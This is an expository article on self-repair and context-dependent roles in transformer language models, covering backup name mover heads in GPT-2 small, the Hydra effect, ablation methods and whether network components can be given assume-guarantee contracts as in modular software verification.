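# Self-repair and context-dependent roles in transformers, and whether network components can have fixed specifications

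## Specifying a system part by part, and the parts of a transformer

When a researcher disables one part of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, later parts often make up for some of the loss. This is called self-repair. Many parts of a transformer also do different jobs in different texts. Both findings come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained network performs and which of its parts perform them. They bear on the old software engineering question of whether anyone can describe one part of a system correctly without describing all the rest.

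Ordinary software can usually be specified part by part. Engineers write a specification for each part, check the part against it, and then use the specification in place of the part. It is much less clear whether anything similar could work for a neural network. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that layers and attention heads divide a network structurally, but that it remains unclear whether these divisions separate meaningful units.

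### Why engineers check software in parts

The main reason is size. Suppose a program consists of ten concurrent processes, each with ten possible states. There are ten billion possible combinations of states, and an eleventh process would multiply that number by ten. Grumberg and Long, in *Model Checking and Modular Verification*, describe this exponential growth as the state explosion problem. Better ways of representing the states make it possible to verify larger systems, but many realistic systems are still too large. Grumberg and Long therefore use the system's existing division into components. They verify properties of the individual components, infer that these hold in the complete system, and deduce further properties from them.

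Proofs that don't enumerate the states have a related problem. The standard way to prove that a system never does something bad is to find an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start, that every possible step preserves, and that rules out the bad outcome. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, argue that invariants become complicated mainly because every step of the entire system has to preserve them. An invariant for one component has to stay true only through that component's steps. They tested the idea on an industrial protocol used at the database company MongoDB. No existing automatic method could find an invariant for the whole protocol, but they found one by working component by component, with some human help.

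Part-by-part checking also changes how people can work. In *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), Jones objected to methods in which developers prove each process correct on its own and only then prove that the processes do not interfere with one another's proofs. A failure at that last stage can invalidate work that people have already built on. Jones wanted each stage of development to depend only on the specifications inherited from the previous stage, and thought this essential for any method meant for large problems.

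### Contracts and how they combine

Few parts of a system behave well in every environment. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, give the example of a circuit whose input lines should carry a 0 or a 1. If a line carries a voltage of 1/2, the output may fall outside the intended range even though the circuit is working correctly. A usable specification therefore includes an assumption about what the part receives and a guarantee about what it then produces. This pair is called a contract, and reasoning with such pairs is called assume-guarantee reasoning. In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), a state satisfies a contract if the assumption excludes that state or if the guarantee holds in it. So a part cannot break its contract on an input that the assumption excludes, but the contract doesn't guarantee anything about the part's output there.

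Contracts become useful when they combine. In the simplest case the output of part 1 is the input of part 2, and the rule runs as follows:

- If A holds of the input to part 1, then G1 holds of its output.
- If G1 holds of the input to part 2, then G2 holds of its output.
- Therefore, if A holds of the input to the whole, G2 holds of the output of the whole.

Two small functions illustrate this. Suppose part 1 squares its input, y = x², and part 2 takes the square root of what it receives and adds one, z = √y + 1. If x lies between −2 and 2, its square lies between 0 and 4, so part 1 satisfies the contract "if −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, then 0 ≤ y ≤ 4". Part 2 needs its own assumption, because a negative number has no real square root. Its contract is "if 0 ≤ y ≤ 4, then 1 ≤ z ≤ 3", since √y then lies between 0 and 2. Chaining the two contracts gives "if −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, then 1 ≤ z ≤ 3" for the whole system,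 so there is no need to work out the combined function.

Suppose someone replaces part 1 with y = |x| + 1. For x between −2 and 2, y is between 1 and 3. That is within the contract's range of 0 to 4, so the conclusion about z still holds. If the replacement is y = 2x instead, part 1 fails the check, since x = −1 gives y = −2. In both cases the engineer only has to check part 1.

The contracts lose detail. The original pair of functions computes exactly z = |x| + 1, but no one could recover this from the two contracts, because "y lies between 0 and 4" leaves out how y depends on x. A guarantee must be strong enough for the next part to rely on, but not so strong that it is false. Finding the right level takes skill. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani, in *You Assume, We Guarantee*, used assume-guarantee reasoning for large verification problems and found that success depended on constructing suitable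 abstractions of the parts.

The idea grew out of work on programs that run at the same time and can interfere with each other. Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy published one of the earliest rules in 1981, for processes that exchange messages. Jones added "rely-conditions" and "guarantee-conditions" for programs that share memory. In the mid-1980s, Amir Pnueli expressed the scheme in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time.

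All of them had to handle circular dependencies between parts, which the simple rule does not cover. (*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes this limit for its own two-part version.) Abadi and Lamport show the danger with two variables, c and d, that both start at 0. One process repeatedly sets c to the current value of d, and another repeatedly sets d to the current value of c. Each process keeps its own variable at 0 as long as the other variable stays at 0, and it is safe to conclude that both stay at 0 forever. But each process also satisfies the contract that its variable will eventually equal 1 if the other one eventually does. Combining these contracts in the same way leads to the conclusion that c and d eventually equal 1, which is false because neither ever changes.

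The two cases differ in whether a violation happens at a definite moment. For "always 0", one of the processes would have to break its guarantee first, while the assumption it relies on still held. Jonsson and Tsay, in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, explain how Misra and Chandy built this into the meaning of a contract by requiring a part to keep its guarantee up to the present step as long as its surroundings kept the assumption up to the step before. A proof can then go forward one step at a time without being circular. The same argument does not work for "eventually 1", because it has no first moment of failure.

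Within a single run of a transformer, later layers depend on earlier ones, but not the reverse. The simple rule fits this structure, at least in principle.

### What a transformer computes

A decoder-only transformer, the design behind the GPT models, takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. It begins by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the text. Each layer then adds two more vectors at every position, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP, short for multilayer perceptron. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update in one line. If h₄ is the vector at some position after layer 4, then

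h₅ = h₄ + (attention output of layer 5) + (MLP output of layer 5).

After the last layer, a token's vector is the sum of its original vector and everything that components have added to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. A component here means anything that adds its output to the stream, whether a single attention head, a whole attention layer, an MLP layer or one neuron. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all layers communicate. A component is said to "read" from the stream when it applies a learned matrix to it, and to "write" to the stream when it adds its output. That output stays in the stream for all later components unless one of them adds the negative of it.

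An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another, and it does so in two separable operations. The query-key part, or QK, settles where the head attends. It compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. The output-value part, or OV, settles what the head writes: it multiplies each of those vectors by a learned matrix. The head's output at position i is then the weighted sum

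output at i = Σⱼ (weight of j for i) × (vector at j) × W_OV.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate the separate roles of QK and OV with a text that contains "Aunt Sally" and, later, "Aunt" again. QK matches the second "Aunt" with the first, so the head attends to "Sally", the word after the first "Aunt". OV copies "Sally" to the current position, which raises its score as the next word.

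Training fixes the matrices, but the model computes the attention weights afresh for every text. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the heads are independent of one another in this sense. Heads in different layers are not independent, because an earlier component can alter the query that a later head forms at the current position, the keys it compares that query with, or the content it copies from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues analyse toy models of at most two layers, without MLPs or normalisation, so their separation of QK and OV is only a starting point for explaining larger models.

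An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, typically four for every dimension of the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in terms of two learned vectors. The neuron multiplies the stream by its input vector to get a single number, which is large when the stream contains the pattern the neuron detects. A fixed nonlinear function turns this number into the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its output vector, scaled by the activation, to the stream.

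Before each attention and MLP layer, and again after the last layer, the model normalises the vector it reads from the stream. This adds nothing to the stream itself. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Many recent models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square instead. In both cases the divisor depends on the whole stream, so a change in one component's output also rescales what all the others contribute.

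After the final normalisation, the model multiplies the vector by a last matrix, the unembedding, to produce one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually work with a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the right continuation is "John", so a natural measure of the model's performance is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary".

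Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, we can split a logit into one contribution per component if we hold the final divisor fixed. If a head's output adds 3 to the logit of "John" and 1 to the logit of "Mary", the head adds 2 to the logit difference, and this is its direct effect. Direct effects are appealing for a part-by-part account because they add up to the whole score.

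### Ablation

A component's direct effect leaves out everything it does through later components. An early head may add nothing directly to the prediction of "John" and still write the information that determines where a later head attends. Maps of attention weights are also incomplete because, as Sawant and Krejčí note, they show where information may flow but not whether the final prediction depends on it.

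Researchers usually find out what a component does by ablating it. They run the model on a text, replace the component's output with something else, let all later components compute from the altered stream, and compare the final scores with the original ones. The difference is the component's total effect. If the model can no longer tell John from Mary without a certain head, the head was doing something the task required.

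Researchers mostly choose among three replacements. Suppose, for simplicity, that a head's output is a single number, which is 4 on one text, 6 on another and 8 on a third, and that a researcher ablates the head on the third. Zero ablation replaces the 8 with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the average over the three texts, which is 6. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another text, either 4 or 6. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, makes the difference between zero and mean ablation precise by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average, here 6 and 2. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, which is specific to this text.

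The choice matters because later components were trained with a head whose output was always around 6, and a 0 may give them inputs unlike any they received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation too aggressive because removing even an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones in later layers. In its experiments, zero ablation required keeping more components to preserve a model's performance on a task.

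Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage that ablation can do. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the text. Spoofing is harm from the replacement itself, which may make later components treat the text as a different one or give them contradictory information. To isolate deletion, they search for the constant replacement that harms the model least. This constant also carries no information about the text, so any extra damage under zero, mean or resample ablation must be spoofing. They measured this for the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, the least harmful constant did only 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7% of the damage of resample ablation and 33.0% of the damage of mean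 ablation. Most of the damage from a standard ablation on this task is therefore spoofing.

The method can still be useful. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) selects five heads in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zero ablation of these heads lowered GSM8K performance by 40.6%, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3%. General abilities fell by about 1% under both. Zero ablation of five randomly chosen heads lowered GSM8K performance by about 6%, with a spread as large as the effect. When a few heads matter this much, the kind of ablation hardly changes the conclusion, but it can when the differences are subtler. The mean ablations tried for *Thinking Sparks!* often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, and the study treats a large drop under zero ablation only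 as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

### The question

Interpretability researchers want to use experiments like these to make statements about single components, such as that a certain head copies names. A contract is the strict form of such a statement. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) already uses assumptions and guarantees to split proofs about neural networks into smaller ones. But a contract is useful only if someone can write it for one part and then rely on it whatever the other parts do.

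Two findings seem to show that a transformer cannot be specified part by part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer causes another to compensate, and Ferrando and colleagues list such self-repair among the reasons it is hard to infer a component's role from ablations. *Successor Heads* (2023) reports that some attention heads help to continue ordered sequences in some texts and help with acronyms, number comparisons or plain copying in others. If a component's contribution depends both on which other components are working and on which text the model is processing, it is not obvious what a fixed specification of that component could contain, or whether there could be one.

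## Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers discovered self-repair by accident. While trying to explain from start to finish how GPT-2 small performs one language task, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, disabled the heads that seemed to produce the answer, and the model still answered correctly. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, credit this work with discovering self-repair.

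### The task

The task is indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference between the receiver's name and the giver's. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and ranked the receiver's name above the giver's 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the receiver's name about 35 times as probable as the giver's.

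One way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 attention heads. A subset of components that carries out a behaviour is called a circuit.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tests what a head contributes by mean ablation, which it calls knocking the head out. This replaces the head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in these sentences, so there is no single right answer, and the average still indicates that a name should come next, but not which one. The original sentences all contain a repeated name, so averaging over them would have kept information about the repetition, which the model has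 to detect as part of the task.

### The circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, but the circuit is easier to follow in the order in which the model runs it:

1. Nine heads in the early and middle layers detect the repeated name. Three of them, the duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Four induction heads, which depend on two previous token heads, attend to the word after the first "John". Both groups write a signal about where the first "John" stands. (Induction heads usually copy the word they attend to, so this is an unusual use of them.)
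2. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) work at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the signal there and write it into the stream at "to". This changes the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John".
3. Three name mover heads, also working at "to", attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

They found the name movers by measuring which heads affect the logits directly. For each head, they replaced its output with the output it gives on a three-name sentence, keeping the outputs of all other heads fixed. Only a few heads in the last layers made a large difference. Replacing the output of heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (the first number is the layer) lowered the logit difference sharply.

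Wang and colleagues also tested whether these three heads copy names in general. They multiplied the residual stream at a name by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test uses the head's own weights and takes its attention as given, so it doesn't depend on what the other late heads do.

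Where a name mover attends depends on other heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from a sentence where Mary is the giver and John the receiver, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16. The name movers still copied the name they attended to, but they now attended to "John", the wrong name.

Two further heads, 10.7 and 11.10, work against the right answer. These negative name mover heads attend to names as the name movers do, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedges the model's predictions, which reduces its loss when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later explained them as heads that lower the scores of words that earlier components have already begun to predict.

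Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict correctly when the model would fail. The circuit rules out repeated names, which only works if the right answer appears once, so they added a sentence that repeats the right answer. In one example, a sentence about Mary having a good day comes before the one in which John hands over a bottle of milk. With the added sentence, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. A specification of the circuit would need to include the assumption that exactly one of the two names appears only once.

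### Knocking out the name movers

The circuit has several heads for each job, so there could easily have been more name movers than the three. To check, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once. If these heads supply the answer, the logit difference should collapse. It fell by only 5%. (Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the knockout and measured a fall from 2.57 to 2.29, about 11%.)

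Wang and colleagues then measured direct effects again, this time in the damaged model. Heads that had helped a little were now the main contributors. The two negative heads pushed against the right answer less than before, and one of them, 10.7, now pushed towards it. The model therefore made up for the loss through both more support for "Mary" and less opposition to it.

From the heads that now favoured the right answer, they selected eight that did not belong to any other group and whose effect was above 2%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. They named these the backup name mover heads. The name suggests a set of identical spares, but in the intact model the eight heads behaved quite differently from one another:

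- Four heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attended to names and copied them much as the name movers do.
- Two heads (10.2 and 11.9) attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both. Equal support for both names cancels out in the logit difference.
- One head (11.2) favoured the first "John" and mostly copied that.
- One head (9.7) attended to the second "John", and seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

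"Backup" therefore describes what the heads contribute after the knockout, not what they compute. The label may even be misleading for heads 9.0 and 9.7, which are in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third. Heads in a layer run in parallel, so the knockout could not have changed what 9.0 and 9.7 write, only what later MLP layers and the final normalisation did with their output.

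Each backup head matters little by itself, and most show an effect only when other heads have already been removed. For example, after Wang and colleagues had knocked out the three name movers and four other backup heads, removing head 11.2 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.37 to 0.95.

*Interpretability in the Wild* does not explain how the compensation works. It suggests that the cause may be dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. However, *The Hydra Effect* later reported similar compensation in a model trained without dropout.

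### Faithfulness and completeness

The knockout showed that a plausible circuit could be missing important heads, so Wang and colleagues needed a way to test for this. Call the full model M and the circuit C, and let F be the average logit difference. F(C) is then the average logit difference when every attention head outside the circuit is knocked out. (The MLP layers keep running. The circuit does not describe them, although the model fails at the task without them.)

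The first criterion, faithfulness, is that the circuit alone should perform about as well as the full model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The gap was 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, which recovers 87% of the full model's score of 3.56.

That percentage depends a lot on how one measures it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation. Scores were higher when they ablated the connections between components instead of whole components, and in one version the median was well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between sentences under any one method, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many sentences. This is a problem for turning a circuit into a specification, because a contract has to hold for every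 input that satisfies its assumption.

Faithfulness can also fail to reveal that a circuit is incomplete, as Wang and colleagues show with a hypothetical model. The model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, which share no components and run in parallel. It combines their results with OR, so it gets the right answer if either circuit does. Suppose the logit difference is 3 when at least one circuit works and 0 when neither does. A researcher who has found only C₁ will measure 3 for both C₁ alone and the full model, so the faithfulness gap will be zero even though the researcher has missed C₂.

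The omission becomes visible if the researcher damages both the circuit and the model in the same way. Knocking out everything in C₁ leaves the researcher's circuit empty, with a logit difference of 0. The model still has C₂ and stays at 3. This leads to the second criterion, completeness: for every set K of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. A complete circuit has to match the model when both are intact and also after any knockout within the circuit.

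Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, argue that standard search methods are bound to miss such cases. Most of these methods ablate a connection and keep it in the circuit only if the output gets worse. When two connections are joined by OR, removing either one does no harm while the other is there, so the search can discard one. A preference for small circuits makes this more likely, because the second connection adds size without adding faithfulness. In experiments on language models, Chen and colleagues found that OR combinations typically join backup paths for the same function.

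### How the circuit did

No one can check completeness exhaustively, because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways. The first two, picking heads at random and removing whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, gave small incompleteness scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The third was a greedy search, which built K one head at a time to find sets whose removal would make the circuit and the model behave differently.

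The greedy search found sets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09. The circuit's entire logit difference was about 3.1, so for the worst of these sets the circuit could not be used to predict what the damaged model would do. The sets were also hard to interpret. One consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, a combination that removing one class of heads at a time would never have produced. Wang and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

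Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller, naive circuit with 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full 26-head circuit's 0.46, so it was the better circuit by faithfulness alone. But random knockouts and knockouts of whole classes were enough to show that it was incomplete, because the model kept performing well where the circuit failed. Under the greedy search, both circuits did about equally badly on completeness. Adding the backup heads fixed the failure that Wang and colleagues already knew about, but other failures they had not yet discovered remained.

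### Reading the circuit as a specification

The naive circuit, used as a specification of how GPT-2 small does this task, accounts well for the intact model. But it wrongly implies that the model cannot name the receiver once the three name movers are gone. The same problem would arise with any circuit that researchers have checked only for faithfulness. Gong and colleagues write that a circuit can explain the intact model and still be incomplete under the intervention that researchers use to test it.

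The knockout experiments don't contradict the claim that a name mover copies the name it attends to. That claim is about the head's function, its fixed map from input to output, and Wang and colleagues tested it on the head's own weights. The claims that failed were about roles, meaning what a head's output contributes to the behaviour in a given run. Two examples are "The model needs these three heads to produce the answer" and "Head 10.10 adds little to the answer", though the second was true whenever the name movers were working.

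Measurements on an intact model test a component only on the inputs that the other components normally produce. The statement about head 10.10 therefore relied on the unstated assumption that heads 9.6 and 9.9, in the layer before it, were working as usual. A contract for head 10.10 would have to state that assumption or guarantee something that holds without it.

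## How much of an ablation is compensated

The name mover knockout covers three heads in one small model, on sentences written for a single task. To find out how common compensation is and how large it usually gets, researchers compare a component's direct effect with its total effect, which they can do for any component on any text.

### Direct and total effect

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and a later head that depends on the first head's output adds another 1. The first head's direct effect is 2, but its total effect is 3 because ablating it also removes the later head's contribution.

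*The Hydra Effect*, by Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind, explains why one would expect an ablation's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect. Ablating a component removes what it adds to the score and may also break later components that depend on it.

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct effect on a language model's score and the total effect of ablating that layer. For most layers and most prompts, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. Outside the late layers, the two were also poorly correlated, so removing a layer that added a lot to the score did not reliably do much harm. The difference between the two effects had to come from later layers, which changed their contributions in ways that counteracted the ablation.

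### Putting a number on self-repair

Rushing and Nanda turn the gap between the two effects into a measure:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct next token. They ablate it by substituting its output on an unrelated text, which adds almost nothing to that token's logit, so the direct effect changes by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Later changes in the network have made up for 0.3 of the 0.5 that the head no longer supplies. The same head could also give other results:

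| Change in logit | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | The whole loss reached the output |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Later changes made up for 60% of the loss |
| 0 | 0.5 | Later changes made up for all of it |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | The model does better without the head |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | The ablation also damaged later computations |

Rushing and Nanda call the last case downstream breakage rather than negative self-repair, and leave it aside. For a head that lowers the score of the correct token, the signs are reversed, so ordinary self-repair is negative. They also subtract the mean logit before measuring anything, so that an equal rise in every logit does not look like repair.

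The measure of self-repair is net: it subtracts any further damage the ablation causes downstream from the compensation by later components. If an ablation removes 0.5 directly, breaks later computations worth another 0.4, and sets off 0.4 of compensation, measured self-repair is zero.

It also combines two quite different situations, which McGrath and colleagues separate with a toy model. Let u be the input, x the output of the component under study, and f everything that later components add. The final score is

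y = x + f(x, u).

In the intact model x = u, and ablating the component sets x to 0. There are two simple choices of f that leave y unchanged:

- **Erasure:** f(x, u) = −x. Later components cancel whatever the component writes. If u = 5, the score is 5 − 5 = 0 in the intact model and 0 − 0 = 0 after the ablation.
- **Self-repair:** f(x, u) = 0 if x = u, and f(x, u) = u otherwise. Later components add nothing while the component works and supply the full amount when it doesn't. If u = 5, the score is 5 + 0 = 5 in the intact model and 0 + 5 = 5 after the ablation.

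In both cases the component has a direct effect of 5 and a total effect of 0, and Rushing and Nanda's formula gives 0 − (−5) = 5. But under erasure the component never influenced the score, while under self-repair it supplied the entire score until the researcher ablated it. McGrath and colleagues use "self-repair" only for the second case. Rushing and Nanda's measure counts both, so a high value does not by itself show that the ablated component mattered in the intact model.

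### Whole layers on factual prompts

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token.

For each prompt, the researchers recorded the direct effect of every attention layer and every MLP layer. Then they ablated one layer, let the rest of the model run, and recorded all the direct effects again. They used resample ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt. A single replacement gave noisy results, so they averaged the effects over replacements from 15 other prompts. Ablating a layer cannot change the layers before it, and any change in a later layer's direct effect is a response to the ablation.

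In the paper's examples, one later attention layer added much more to the score after an ablation than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. For instance, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Many MLP layers also lowered the score of the most likely token by less than before. The name "hydra effect" refers to the later attention layer's increased contribution, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

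To measure the size of the response across all prompts, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in direct effect over all later layers. They called this sum the compensatory effect. For each ablated attention layer, they plotted it against the layer's original direct effect, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line. The fit gives two numbers that are easy to confuse:

- The variance explained shows how closely the points follow the line, and so how predictable the compensation is.
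- The slope shows how much of each lost logit the later layers restore.

Suppose a layer adds 1, 2 and 3 logits on three prompts, and later layers restore 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 when that layer is ablated. A line fitted to the restored logits against the lost logits explains 100% of the variance, but the later layers have restored only 10% of the lost logits. Later layers could also restore most of the lost logits on average, but so erratically that the line explains very little of the variance.

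In Chinchilla, compensation was most predictable for layer 23 of 32, where the fit explained 92% of the variance. The slope was below one for every layer past layer 13, so compensation there was incomplete on average. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later layers together restored about 70% of what the ablation removed. If one of these layers adds 2 to the answer's logit, ablating it lowers that logit by only about 0.6.

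This description doesn't fit the early or last layers. Early layers have almost no direct effect to restore, although ablating them does a lot of harm. The last layers have a direct effect, but few layers come after them that could compensate for its loss.

The name "Hydra effect", which suggests that another attention layer takes over, also fits only some of the results. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, later attention layers accounted for much of the compensation. When they ablated layer 23, where the 92% comes from and compensation was most predictable, nearly all of it came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less after the ablation.

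The study covers one model and one kind of prompt, and ablating a whole attention layer removes many heads at once. It also measures only the logit of one token. McGrath and colleagues point out that the later layer might restore only this logit, or might also replace other information that the ablated layer would have written, and that their experiments cannot distinguish these cases. The difference matters for a contract on a later component, because its assumption would be about the contents of the residual stream, and a restored logit doesn't show that these are back to normal.

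### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing whole layers was too drastic and that ablating single heads would give cleaner results. They also wanted to test more than prompts written for one task. They ablated heads one at a time in models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. For Pythia and the smaller GPT-2 models, they used a million tokens of The Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on.

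Rushing and Nanda measured each head's self-repair on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. Most heads contribute substantially to the correct token in only a few places, so an average over all tokens would mix a head's real contributions with a lot of noise.

Compensation was widespread. In all these models, ablating many of the later-layer heads changed the logit clearly less than their direct effect would suggest. This was true even of heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where only the final normalisation can compensate because no attention or MLP layer follows. Compensation was incomplete, since ablating these heads still lowered the score by a small but noticeable amount when averaged over the text.

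The results for single heads are as noisy as those for layers. In Pythia-410M, heads 22.11 and 20.6 show self-repair on average, but on individual tokens the amount ranges from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, in which case the model predicts the correct token better without the head. For two other heads, 23.1 and 20.14, the direct effect on a token has no clear relation to the loss from ablation. This is surprising for 20.14, which has a substantial direct effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the rest of the network may compensate for nearly all of it.

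Rushing and Nanda therefore reject rules like "late heads are repaired by 70%". Even a fair average is hard to define. If a head adds 0.01 to one token's logit, and changes in later components add 0.3 after the head is ablated, self-repair on that token is 3,000% of the direct effect. A few such tokens can dominate the mean. They cap each token's percentage between 0% and 100% to prevent this, but the capped average doesn't show how repair is distributed across tokens. An average of 30% could mean that every token recovers 30% of its loss, or that three tokens in ten recover all of it and the others none.

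For a contract, the variation in compensation across tokens is a bigger problem than the average amount. The claim that ablating a head causes a net loss of at most half its direct effect could hold on average but still fail on thousands of tokens.

### Circuits found through ablation

If ablation understates what components do, the circuits that researchers have found with it may be wrong. Rushing and Nanda think the damage is limited, because a researcher can decide which components belong to a circuit without knowing the exact effect of each one. A few components usually matter far more than the others, so even a large error rarely changes which ones rank highest. If one head has an effect of 3 logits and most have less than 0.05, a 70% reduction still leaves the first head at 0.9. McGrath and colleagues similarly argue that ablation still provides some signal for automated searches as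 long as compensation stays below 100%.

This argument works well for ordinary text, where compensation is usually partial. Rushing and Nanda concede that compensation may be complete, or more than complete, on narrow sets of texts. They also say that if some components are repaired much more than others, those near the cutoff may fall on the wrong side of it.

Circuit researchers usually study narrow sets of texts, and in one such case, ablating the name movers had almost no effect. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name movers together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so the separate ablations missed nearly half of the damage.

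The reply also helps less with specifications than with circuits. A list of the right components is a good start, but a specification must also define what each component guarantees.

### Larger and newer models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed recent measurements in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They tested six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Mary and John task. The models were all trained on the same data in the same order, which makes them useful for studying the effect of size. Gupta and colleagues ablated retrieval heads, which find the right name in the text and raise its score, much like the name movers in GPT-2 small. They then subtracted the fall in the logit difference from the direct contribution they had removed, which is Rushing and Nanda's measure applied to a group of heads.

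Removing the same number of heads from two models can do very different amounts of damage. Gupta and colleagues therefore adjusted each ablation to remove roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution, and tested it on 2,000 new sentences. The shares in the last column follow from their averages:

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Change in logit difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% |
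| 1B | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models did slightly better after losing the heads. The two largest restored only about a third of the loss. Because there is only one model of each size, chance differences between training runs could explain some of the pattern, but the contrast between small and large models is big.

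The share also depends on how much a researcher removes. When Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten strongest retrieval heads in each model, removing between 1.3 and 3.7 logits, the smallest model restored about 80% of the loss and the largest about 29%. Pythia-410M therefore compensates for 108% or 80% of the loss on the same task, depending on the size of the ablation.

Later components can respond strongly even when the compensated share is low. Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation in the 12-billion-parameter model while holding the most responsive later heads at their original outputs, and the loss rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. When they also froze two heads that normally suppress the answer, it reached 1.02. Without these responses, then, the total effect would have exceeded the direct effect of 0.85, as one would expect. Large models do compensate, but the ablation also causes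 further damage, and the two partly cancel in the net figure.

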